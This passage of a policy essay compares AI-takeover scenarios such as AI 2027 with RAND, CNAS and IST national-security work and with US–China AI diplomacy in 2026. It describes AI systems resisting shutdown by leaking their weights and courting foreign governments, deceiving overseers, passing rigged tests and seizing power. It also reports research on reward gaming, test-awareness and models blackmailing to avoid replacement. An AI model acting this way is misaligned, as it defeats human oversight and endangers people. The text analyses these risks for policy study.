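The remaining assumption is that a coordinated effort by misaligned AGIs could overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues find this difficult to assess because it depends on what the systems can do, what safeguards surround sensitive operations, and how well states defend key resources. They suggest that a takeover by military AI systems might resemble an ordinary military coup, but they decline to say how one would happen, since models based on human coups may not apply. The incidents of 2026 are little help here because breaking into a company's servers is very different from commanding an army.

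This leaves a large gap in the scenario, because the other three assumptions could all be true and the coup could still fail. It also makes the AGI Coup hard to use for planning, since an official trying to prevent the coup would not know whether to start with the armed forces, the power grid or the data centres.

In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, Agent-4 lets Chinese spies steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with China's leading model. After the American government orders its shutdown, it leaks its own weights and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them keep up with the United States. Agent-4 expects some governments to accept because they fear American domination more than they distrust an AI, and they would believe they were using it as a tool. A critic can question each step, for example by asking whether a government would run a system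 that Washington had just judged more likely than not to be misaligned.

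## Misaligned AI or adversary states as the central threat

A government that agreed to shelter Agent-4 would be betting that American power was more dangerous than an AI system with its own goals. Officials face a milder version of this choice when they decide how to divide their effort between staying ahead of China and making sure their own AI systems obey them.

### How the texts weigh the two threats

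In *AI 2027*, China is the main reason for haste, and misalignment causes the catastrophe. If Agent-4 had been loyal, the Race ending would have been a contest between two superpowers, much like RAND's Cold War 2. If DeepCent had been two years behind, the committee would have lost little by suspending Agent-4, though OpenBrain's American competitors would still have given it some reason to hurry.

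The same thought experiment has a different result for the worlds Pavel and colleagues describe for RAND. Removing misalignment would eliminate the AGI Coup and part of the Wild Frontier but hardly change most of the others. Cold War 2, Authoritarian Advantage and Mushroom Cloud Computing would make little sense without hostility between the United States and China. Alignment still matters well beyond the AGI Coup, because several of the other worlds depend on its success.

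Stokes's CNAS report lists loss of control as one of five mechanisms and asks how each could make Washington or Beijing gain or lose power. This approach suits a limited disaster, such as a failure that cripples one country's electrical grid, better than it suits an AI takeover. If both governments lost power to an AI system, there would be no balance of power between them to measure.

| Text | Role of adversary states | Role of misaligned AI |
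|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Chinese competition discourages a pause | Kills nearly everyone in the Race ending |
| Pavel and colleagues | Shape most of the eight worlds | Takes over in one world and does damage in another |
| Stokes, for CNAS | Provide the subject of the whole report | One of five ways the balance of power could shift |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Could fight a catastrophic war or impose a tyranny | Disempowers or destroys humanity in one of five scenarios |

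Counting the scenarios that feature misaligned AI is a poor way to measure how much scenario writers worry about it. If Pavel and colleagues had replaced their centralisation axis with one for whether alignment succeeds, four of their eight worlds would have contained misaligned AI, even with no change in their opinions.

Counting the scenarios also leaves out how likely and how harmful each one is. Suppose a planner gives the AGI Coup a 30 per cent chance and each of the other seven worlds 10 per cent, and thinks the coup would do ten times as much harm as each of the others. The coup is one of eight worlds, but it accounts for about 81 per cent of the expected harm (3 ÷ 3.7).

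Recommendations are better evidence, because they show where an author wants governments to put their effort. The summary of Stokes's report lists nine recommendations, of which four mention China and none mentions misalignment or loss of control. Some could still help with both threats, such as talks with China and better tracking of frontier systems. But preparing to steal AGI if China builds it first could add to the danger, because a stolen copy of a misaligned model would also be misaligned.

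### Why either threat might be the greater one

Rival states already exist, and governments know a good deal about their forces and aims. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, cites a Stanford index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 17 points in 2023 to about 3 in 2026. It also cites a July 2026 press investigation into a proposed deal in which Russia would trade combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian drone now in use has already benefited. Officials can reasonably guess what such adversaries will do next, but nobody can do that for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

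A threat that is easier to measure isn't necessarily larger. Even the intentions of states can be hard to read, and Stokes uses four interpretations to make sense of China's AGI policy.

The case for putting misaligned AI first rests on the scale of the harm. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a misaligned superintelligence may take over if the United States fails to align or control it. Such a system could defeat every state at once, including the one that built it, whereas a victorious China would still need a population to govern. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota also treat permanent tyranny under one country's superintelligence as a catastrophe, so the comparison partly depends on how much worse extinction would be than tyranny.

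IAPS also describes how a small lead in AI could become a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning great military superiority over rivals. In this scenario, the leading country automates AI research, pulls further ahead, interferes with its rivals' AI projects and eventually builds new weapons. An official who fears that China could gain such an advantage already believes that advanced AI could overcome a superpower's armed forces, so she should also worry about what the AI would do if it stopped obeying its owner.

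But she could fear China more without contradicting herself. A system with a government behind it can use that government's factories, soldiers and legal authority, while a rogue system would have to acquire its own. There may be a period when AI can win a war for a state but can't defeat all states by itself. This period might last months in a fast takeoff or decades in a slow one.

### How rivalry shortens safety work

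The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which IST quotes, says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress had already received similar advice in 2024, when a congressional commission on China made a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI its main recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

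Such a policy involves a tradeoff. Suppose an American laboratory can deploy a powerful system now or test it for another year. Deploying now carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster from misalignment, which a year of testing would reduce to 10 per cent. A Chinese laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of deploying first if the Americans deploy now and a 30 per cent chance if they wait a year to test. Unless both countries agree to test, the Chinese laboratory will skip the extra year, and its system will carry the 20 per cent risk.

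| Choice | Disaster from misalignment | China leads with an aligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither laboratory tests | 20% | 4% |
| Only the American laboratory tests | 13% | 24% |
| Both test for a year | 10% | 4.5% |

The 13 per cent chance of disaster combines a 70 per cent chance that the tested American system comes first, with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and a 30 per cent chance that the untested Chinese system does, with a 20 per cent risk. If only the Americans test, they cut the chance of disaster by 7 percentage points but raise the chance of Chinese leadership by 20. That is worthwhile only if disaster would be at least about three times as bad as Chinese leadership. Two officials could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait. If both laboratories test, the chance of disaster falls further and the Americans give up almost nothing.

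In a model from RAND, each side decides whether to accelerate by weighing the benefits it expects from being first against risks that include unaligned AGI, war between great powers and non-experts using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The model suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks, meaning that each side knows about the risks, knows that the other side knows, and so on. In the Slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese leaders find that fearing the risks privately isn't enough.

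Misalignment could also reduce rivalry, because it threatens both sides. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds accumulating risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation to mathematical games between competing players. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. This cooperation requires governments to believe the risks are real, so evidence about misalignment could greatly affect relations between states.

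An agreement with China wouldn't remove every reason to hurry, because American laboratories would still face competition from one another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies.

What states expect to gain from AGI also affects how fast they pursue it. Frelinger and Mueller trace the all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If that expectation is wrong, governments could accept the danger of misaligned AI in return for a lead that soon disappears. The Perry World House collection considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when a government might act on a false belief that its rival is about to succeed.

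### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises show what people recommend when they have to act before they know which threat they face. Each exercise lasts about two hours and takes 10 to 16 players through a crisis in two turns. In most of the published runs, the players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

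The Two Moonshots game, reported by Predd and colleagues, concerns China's 12-month AGI programme. In it, an American company claims to have reached AGI first and asks for government support. Players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were technically credible. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies, and some options would have given laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

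Players then disagreed about whether falling behind China or threats to humanity mattered more. Those more worried about China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. How players defined AGI also affected how quickly they wanted to act. Someone who thought the company had built an AI that could do useful office work could wait for a proper assessment, while someone who thought it had secured a lasting lead for America might want to act that night.

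The Robot Insurgency game starts with a cyberattack of unknown origin on machines and infrastructure. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to seize factories, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND ran this game four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux et al., *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025). Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, including seven current or former principals, the most senior group. Analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the remaining 33. The mix varied from 12 analysts among 14 players in the first run to 11 officials and no analysts in the last.

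Players in every run discussed who was responsible, because each answer called for a different response.

| Suspected attacker | Recommended response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

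The first and last responses are incompatible, because a government that moves forces towards the Taiwan Strait can hardly expect China to open its networks to joint inspection in the same week. Blaming the wrong attacker could be disastrous. Washington might lose the partner it most needed if it blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, or share its defensive plans with the attacker if it blamed an AI for a Chinese one.

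The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them respond more aggressively. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Many of the tools the players wanted don't exist yet or are inadequate. They asked for a way to trace AI agents to their owners, communications that an AI couldn't compromise, and a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. They also wanted ways to counterattack, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two of the runs, players disagreed about the public's role. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that citizens would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

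The exercises don't show which threat is more likely. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency and tells players in the second turn that a rogue AI is to blame. Real officials may get no such confirmation, or get it too late. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an American company's own tests, so a government that had assumed a foreign attacker would have been wrong.

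RAND could test how much the evidence affects players' responses by giving comparable groups the same attack, but telling one there was a 70 per cent chance that China was responsible and another there was a 70 per cent chance that a rogue AI was. If both groups still mobilised against China, habit would be influencing the response more than the evidence. RAND already plans further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly.

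### Alignment as a military reliability problem

CNAS's *Off Target* (March 2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers and two colleagues, approaches misalignment as a practical problem for the military. Even an officer who gives no thought to human extinction needs to know whether a targeting system will pick the right targets.

Armed forces have long experience with unreliable machines. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery stopped it from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers can find such faults in conventional software by tracing its rules, but they can't tell what a neural network will do by reading its code, because it learned its behaviour from data.

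CNAS argues that misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability because a more capable system may do more damage. Suppose the navy asks Clerk, the imaginary office model, to distribute spare parts and scores it on how many ships pass inspection. Clerk learns to send parts to ships due for inspection, so its score is high while other ships run short. A smarter successor would predict inspections better and make the shortages worse. If Clerk had just been bad at counting parts, a smarter model would have fixed the problem.

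Something similar happened in an experiment where people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in a war if the model can recognise the test. On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. CNAS acknowledges that some of the most alarming results, such as models blackmailing a fictional executive to avoid replacement, came from contrived situations, and that misbehaviour in ordinary use had so far been less severe.

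War may also bring out problems that peacetime use does not. Enemies try to deceive AI systems and put them in situations their training never covered. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but an intelligence agency may need one that keeps secrets, deceives an enemy or helps the agency use force. The model must do these things only when authorized, and must not learn to deceive its own commanders.

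Government buyers could make the problem worse by accident. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes the text reveals a plan to cheat. If the Pentagon rejected every model whose reasoning contained such a plan, developers would have an incentive to train the plans out of the text, and the models might keep cheating without writing it down. CNAS wants the government to develop enough expertise to avoid this mistake. It also recommends running exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, and buying from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's.

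CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, and the decisive edge to go to whoever can field reliable systems. This gives an official who cares only about beating China a reason to fund alignment research. The argument is strongest for failures that show up early, because a force whose AI keeps misdirecting supplies will fall behind one whose AI works. It is much weaker for a system that performs well until it has enough power to stop obeying. For example, Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gives its government excellent advice, so a military that judged it by results would trust it more over time.

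### What security practitioners fear

The most direct evidence on how people in national security compare the threats is a survey that IST published in September 2026. IST invited 350 people, and 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 per cent had worked for the American government, for a median of ten years. IST recruited them through professional networks and did not seek a representative sample. Its partner and funder for the survey was the Future of Life Institute, which organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. People already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

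When respondents ranked their top three threats from AI to American national security, 72 per cent included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 per cent included automated disinformation. Vulnerabilities in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI each appeared in 39 per cent of rankings. These results support the view that the security community worries most about human enemies, though "adversarial misuse" covers criminals and terrorists as well as states.

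Their answers about loss of control were less typical of that community's scenarios. The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Yet only 26 per cent gave a chance of 10 per cent or more that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Many respondents must therefore think AI could escape control with consequences far less severe than the Race ending. The catastrophe question also covers both threats, since a state could kill 10 million people by using AI to design a pathogen.

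IST's most striking claim is that 61 per cent put the risk of such a catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. This figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Of those, 45 per cent put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16 per cent put it in the same range. In one passage IST says most of them rated the risk above their limit, which the figures don't support.

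| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China? | 54% increase, 7% reduce, 27% uncertain |
| Should America pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | 61% yes, 10% no, 17% uncertain |
| Should policy favour speed or safety? | 29% speed, 32% safety, 38% a balance |
| Could operators regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace? | 28% somewhat confident, 48% it depends on implementation, 26% doubtful or think it may be impossible |

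Only 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered the last question, and none was highly confident. The even split over speed and safety suggests that fear of adversaries does not lead most practitioners to adopt the Pentagon's position on imperfect alignment.

Some of the respondents' fears involve neither a hostile state nor a misaligned system. Their top concern about military AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could follow, and 62 per cent placed this in their top three. In a separate section on nuclear weapons, also with 42 respondents, 62 per cent chose erroneous or ambiguous warnings from AI as a leading risk. An AI system could work as its designers intended and still report an attack that wasn't happening, leaving a president ten minutes to decide how to respond. Neither alignment research nor winning the race to AGI would do much to prevent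 that.

IST stopped collecting answers on 15 July, just before the Hugging Face attack became public, so the results show what practitioners thought before they had a prominent real case of AI agents breaking out of a test. Asking the same people the same questions again could show whether the case led them to rank loss of control higher or whether they saw it as a cybersecurity issue.

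## War and diplomacy in AI-safety scenarios

Many practitioners expressed a fear of escalation in IST's survey, and the same fear recurs throughout *AI 2027*. Both governments in the story prepare for war, but war does not break out in either ending.

### The military side of AI 2027

Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. In AI 2027, American officials start to ask in August 2027 whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. In the Race ending, Agent-5 offers to build weapons that would weaken deterrence further. AI 2027 suggests a few thousand underwater drones that could find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once. The United States and China also build missile interceptors, and missiles that are harder to intercept.

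Taiwan matters because its chipmaker TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. As early as mid-2026, Chinese leaders discuss blockading or invading the island, and hawks urge action again in August 2027. In the Slowdown ending, China considers war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown, but it never goes to war.

Cyberattacks, by contrast, become routine. The first American retaliation for the theft of Agent-2 does little because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. In the Slowdown ending, later attacks slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent in December 2027 and by 40 per cent in February 2028, partly because China has to spend time on defence.

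America's allies know very little about OpenBrain's models. The company has agreed to show them to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so the institute never hears about the secret ones. In August 2027, the US government gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3 to win goodwill in case of a conflict. In October, allied governments realise that they have mostly seen obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

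Military production rises sharply in 2028. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts buying car factories in February. American plants make about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. It then projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year, which at the same ratio would require converting every American car plant. OpenBrain would therefore need either far more factories or far more productive ones within about four months.

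Both endings lead to a treaty in which the two countries' AI systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1. In the Slowdown version, Consensus-1 must enforce the treaty regardless of later orders, and both countries gradually switch to chips that can run nothing else. Neither government has to trust the other, because one that reneges after 30 per cent of its chips have been replaced would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as its rival.

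### What the story leaves thin

The states in *AI 2027* are simpler than real ones. Taiwan's government makes no decisions, although two superpowers are planning around its factories. European summits do not visibly influence any American choice. Pavel and colleagues, in contrast, make allies essential to one of RAND's scenarios.

AI 2027 covers crisis signalling in one sentence, in which the United States and China reposition forces around Taiwan in February 2027 to show that they are serious. In a real crisis, an American admiral might mistake ships that Beijing sent as a warning for the start of a blockade. The scenario does not describe how either government would tell a warning from a blockade, or whom it would call to check.

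Domestic politics gets more attention. Congress issues subpoenas, OpenBrain's net approval falls to minus 35 per cent, and AI dominates the 2028 election. But public opinion hardly limits what the President does abroad. Most Americans favour negotiating with China in November 2027, but he refuses. In the Slowdown ending, he agrees in July 2028 to replace the country's AI chips under a treaty with China, and replacement is under way by August, with no delay from senators, generals or chip companies.

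In AI 2027, procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026. By 2028, the special economic zones have waived most regulations, and the Pentagon has first claim on the new robots.

Verification receives more attention than any of these. An appendix to *AI 2027* compares four methods.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Spies, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | A well-guarded hidden server could escape notice |
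| Switching chips off | Inspectors confirm that the chips are not running | Very expensive, and in the long run it favours the better smuggler |
| Monitoring devices | Tamper-resistant hardware reports what each chip is doing | Each side has to let the other help design and install the devices |
| AI lie detectors | Officials answer questions about their country's compliance | Politicians do not want reliable lie detectors |

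A secret data centre with 5 per cent of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast, so the forecasters think some cheating would be tolerable for a while. They consider politics a bigger obstacle than technology.

But all four methods check what governments are doing, while the worst failure in the story comes from an AI system. In the Race ending, both governments comply with the treaty under international monitoring, and the system they installed later kills them. In the Slowdown ending, American diplomats offer China tests to show that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. The Chinese have older models run the tests in their own data centres, where DeepCent-2 may already control security, and DeepCent-2 passes.

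### Lindsay on war and human judgment

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and international security at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole genre in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", defining AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. He also points out that AI companies and defence contractors both profit when officials believe a rival may win the race.

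Lindsay's military argument starts from the idea that war is a costly form of bargaining. A commander has to observe, orient, decide and act. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data, but none of them can make the judgments that guide the process, such as what a country values and how much it will sacrifice. Lindsay thinks machines cannot make these judgments because they have no stake in the outcome, so more automation makes armies depend even more on people.

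AI systems have improved a great deal since Lindsay wrote, but better test scores would not rebut his argument about whether machines can care. The forecasters could instead reply that their scenario does not need machines to replace human judgment. In the scenario, American officials in 2028 still have to approve Agent-5's major decisions, and they almost always accept its advice. Good decisions could still require human judgment, but the officials might not exercise it. Lindsay himself lists officers who depend too much on AI among the real dangers.

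Treating war as bargaining also helps explain why the story's arms race is dangerous. Suppose the United States and China dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. If China has a 40 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 20 to China (0.4 × 100 − 20) and 40 to the United States. Any settlement that gives China between 20 and 60 is better for both than war.

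Suppose both sides expect American AI to reduce China's chance of winning to 5 per cent within a year. Fighting would then be worth −15 to China, so it would have to accept even an offer of nothing. China therefore does better by fighting now, unless Washington can make a binding promise today to give it at least 20 next year.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the same problem without the numbers. A country three months behind in the race to superintelligence might have to choose between giving up and doing something drastic, such as striking data centres, though the danger could also push both sides into a deal. RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing follows similar reasoning. The Consensus-1 treaty addresses the problem by binding both countries' future behaviour. If war is a form of bargaining, the treaty is one of the most important parts of the story, and the politics of reaching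 it needed more space there.

### Buterin on stronger defenders

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the scenario's superintelligence for the sake of argument, though he expects it later than 2027. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay much the same. The scenario's graphics imply cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world capable of this should also be able to protect itself from a biological attack in 2030.

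Buterin combines three defences. Better air filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. With this combined 18-fold reduction, a person who would otherwise infect 15 others would infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. If nobody could detect the new disease, the factor of 3 would disappear and the same person would infect 2.5 others. Buterin therefore wants sensors that look for unknown viral sequences in the environment.

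He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If good bug-finding AI is widely available, developers can fix their software before attackers see it. People could also run a personal AI that warns them when another system is manipulating them. These defences need not be perfect, because even a substantial chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. That fits Consensus-1, which delays its attack unusually long to be sure of success.

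Buterin argues that defence against the leading AI can work only if that AI does not control all local security forces, cannot hack everyone's defences at once and does not dominate the flow of information. In the Race ending, Consensus-1 has no rival by 2030 and has captured governments and media. Buterin expects the world's second-strongest AI to install the defensive sensors and filters, but in the story the two strongest systems have already merged their interests. Defenders would need an independent AI before 2029, and the forecasters expect open models to be too far behind to serve as one.

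The two sides disagree less about cyberattack than they seem to. The forecasters cite a theoretical paper suggesting that better AI will eventually favour cyber defence, and their Slowdown ending includes a cyber deadlock between America and China.

They differ more over policy. In the Slowdown ending, Washington puts half the world's AI computing power into one company to stay ahead of China. Buterin thinks a single dominant AI is itself dangerous, because nobody could stop it if its alignment failed. He supports slowing down, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware, but wants several actors to stay close to the frontier.

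### Whether an AGI race would weaken deterrence

In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about where the danger lies. Kreps, who argues for speed, worries most about a long period in which governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI. Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and he fears that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

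*AI 2027* gives Brundage some support, at least as a picture of how a race might go. Kreps wants a race that is both faster and more transparent, but in the scenario OpenBrain becomes more secretive as it speeds up. Beijing learns about OpenBrain's best models mainly through spies, and after August 2027 it has no spies left at the company.

James Fearon doubts that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly every enemy weapon using a plan it had never tested in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems offline. Even if an attack had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear weapons, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction and to turn societies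 against themselves.

If he is right, the underwater drones in the Race ending would give neither country a safe first strike. Agent-5 gains power without one, by advising the officials who command nuclear weapons. It avoids an open coup partly because people still control those weapons.

Karl Mueller adds that false beliefs can also cause a war. Even if a disarming attack is impossible, a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of one may attack the rival's AI programme. He suggests three ways to prevent this: protecting the programme so that an attack would probably fail, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance, for example by sharing technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

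Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that conventional arms control is poorly suited to AI because civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. This is a more serious objection to the forecasters' monitoring devices than technical difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware, but the cartel would not reveal a misaligned civilian system.

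### The forecasters' case on factories, hacking and states

*AI 2027* defends its speed of production by comparing it with the Second World War. The American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber an hour. Conversion in the scenario is about five times faster, which would reduce three years to about seven months, because superintelligent systems keep in touch with every supplier and tell each worker which part to fit where. Its forecasters also cite the rapid construction of one of Elon Musk's data centres as a modern example, but they treat the figures for it with great caution.

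Better planning would remove delays caused by missing parts and poor coordination. It would do less to shorten a new missile's flight tests or the time a crew needs to learn to trust it. Even Alexander is sceptical that industry could move so fast, though he says his objection is based only on vague rules of thumb.

The answer on procurement is stronger for cyberattacks, because software doesn't need a factory. Alexander predicted that governments would become frightened of AI's use in hacking before its use in biological weapons, because models were improving especially fast at coding and hackers don't need a laboratory. He expected governments to step in once hacking frightened them.

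The forecasters also modeled states in their tabletop exercises, which helped them work out concrete moves, but who took part matters more than how much they practiced. The outside reviewers they describe include dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology, but expertise in AI governance is different from experience managing a military crisis. Someone with that experience, such as a former diplomat, might have asked what happened after the ships moved.

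### US–China diplomacy in 2026

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI before the story was published. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces these talks to a 2023 meeting in California, which led to talks in Switzerland the next year. There the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

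The Trump administration initially showed little interest in continuing. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Officials explored an emergency channel before the leaders met in Beijing in May, and the leaders then told their representatives to set one up.

The formal announcement followed Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September. The White House described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments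 are negotiating about systems like Agent-5. Both governments also promised a channel for reporting incidents.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the US-China AI incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, since neither can warn the other about an incident it has not heard of.

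Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game struggled to make that distinction and wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that U.S.-China relations would allow.

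On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that a US-China dialogue on AI had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He expected the two governments to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development.

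| Subject | In *AI 2027* | In 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First military alarm | Agent-2's hacking ability | Mythos's hacking ability | Anticipated |
| Official response to it | Tighter security and closer military ties | Talks with China as well | Partly missed |
| Chinese approaches | Washington rebuffs them in August 2027 | Both governments agree to talk | Missed so far |
| Content of diplomacy | Pauses, arms control and a binding treaty | Incident reports and testing methods | Far more modest |
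| Link to trade | None of importance | Part of a package with tariffs and investment | Missed |

The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the real negotiators have not yet faced the pressure in their story. Washington could still refuse a deal that requires major concessions in 2027 after agreeing to one that required minor concessions in 2026. However, the September package included recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to InfoCom, so each government now has other benefits to lose if the relationship collapses. The rivals in the story have little to bargain over except AI.

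### Which omissions would change the ending

Consensus-1 values certainty over speed, so longer procurement times and slower factories might postpone the killing by some years without preventing it. The delay would save people only if they used it to build defences that Consensus-1 did not control.

More assertive allies would make little difference to the Race ending, because they have no comparable AI. They could prevent the final events of the Slowdown ending, in which countries join a world government under obvious American control. Fearon's argument is also a stronger objection to the Slowdown ending, because a China with a secure nuclear deterrent would have less reason to accept an unequal bargain, although its own AI, DeepCent-2, could still betray it.

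In AI 2027, the effect of a crisis over Taiwan depends on its date. A blockade in mid-2026 would have cut OpenBrain's chip supply more than a year before Agent-4 exists. By August 2027 the company has most of the chips it needs, and superintelligence is four months away. Attacks on the data centres could still prevent superintelligence, but they would risk nuclear war. Better crisis signalling could therefore determine whether the scenario reaches either of its endings.

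In AI 2027, diplomacy could change the outcome if it worked before October 2027, when the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The committee decides this largely because DeepCent is two months behind, and two changed votes would reverse the decision. An incident channel would probably not change those votes, because it obliges nobody to stop. An agreement with inspections that also required DeepCent to pause might change them.

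A treaty signed after Agent-5 exists would be worse than no treaty unless the governments could determine the jointly designed AI's goals. They would need tests that no suspect AI had helped design, run or guard. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is the closest diplomacy has come in 2026 to addressing this problem.

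## Frontier laboratories in national-security scenarios

Governments can share methods for testing AI models, but the companies that build them decide which models outsiders can test. In *AI 2027*, decisions like this determine the ending. National-security scenarios also include companies but rarely show them making decisions.

### Companies in the RAND and CNAS texts

Pavel and colleagues list the relationship between governments and private industry among six factors that shape RAND's eight worlds. They asked experts what would happen if companies led AGI development while the US government struggled to understand it, and what would happen if the government took over, for instance by nationalising the computing power needed for training. The experts thought that neither governments nor companies could govern AGI alone, and several favoured a partnership.

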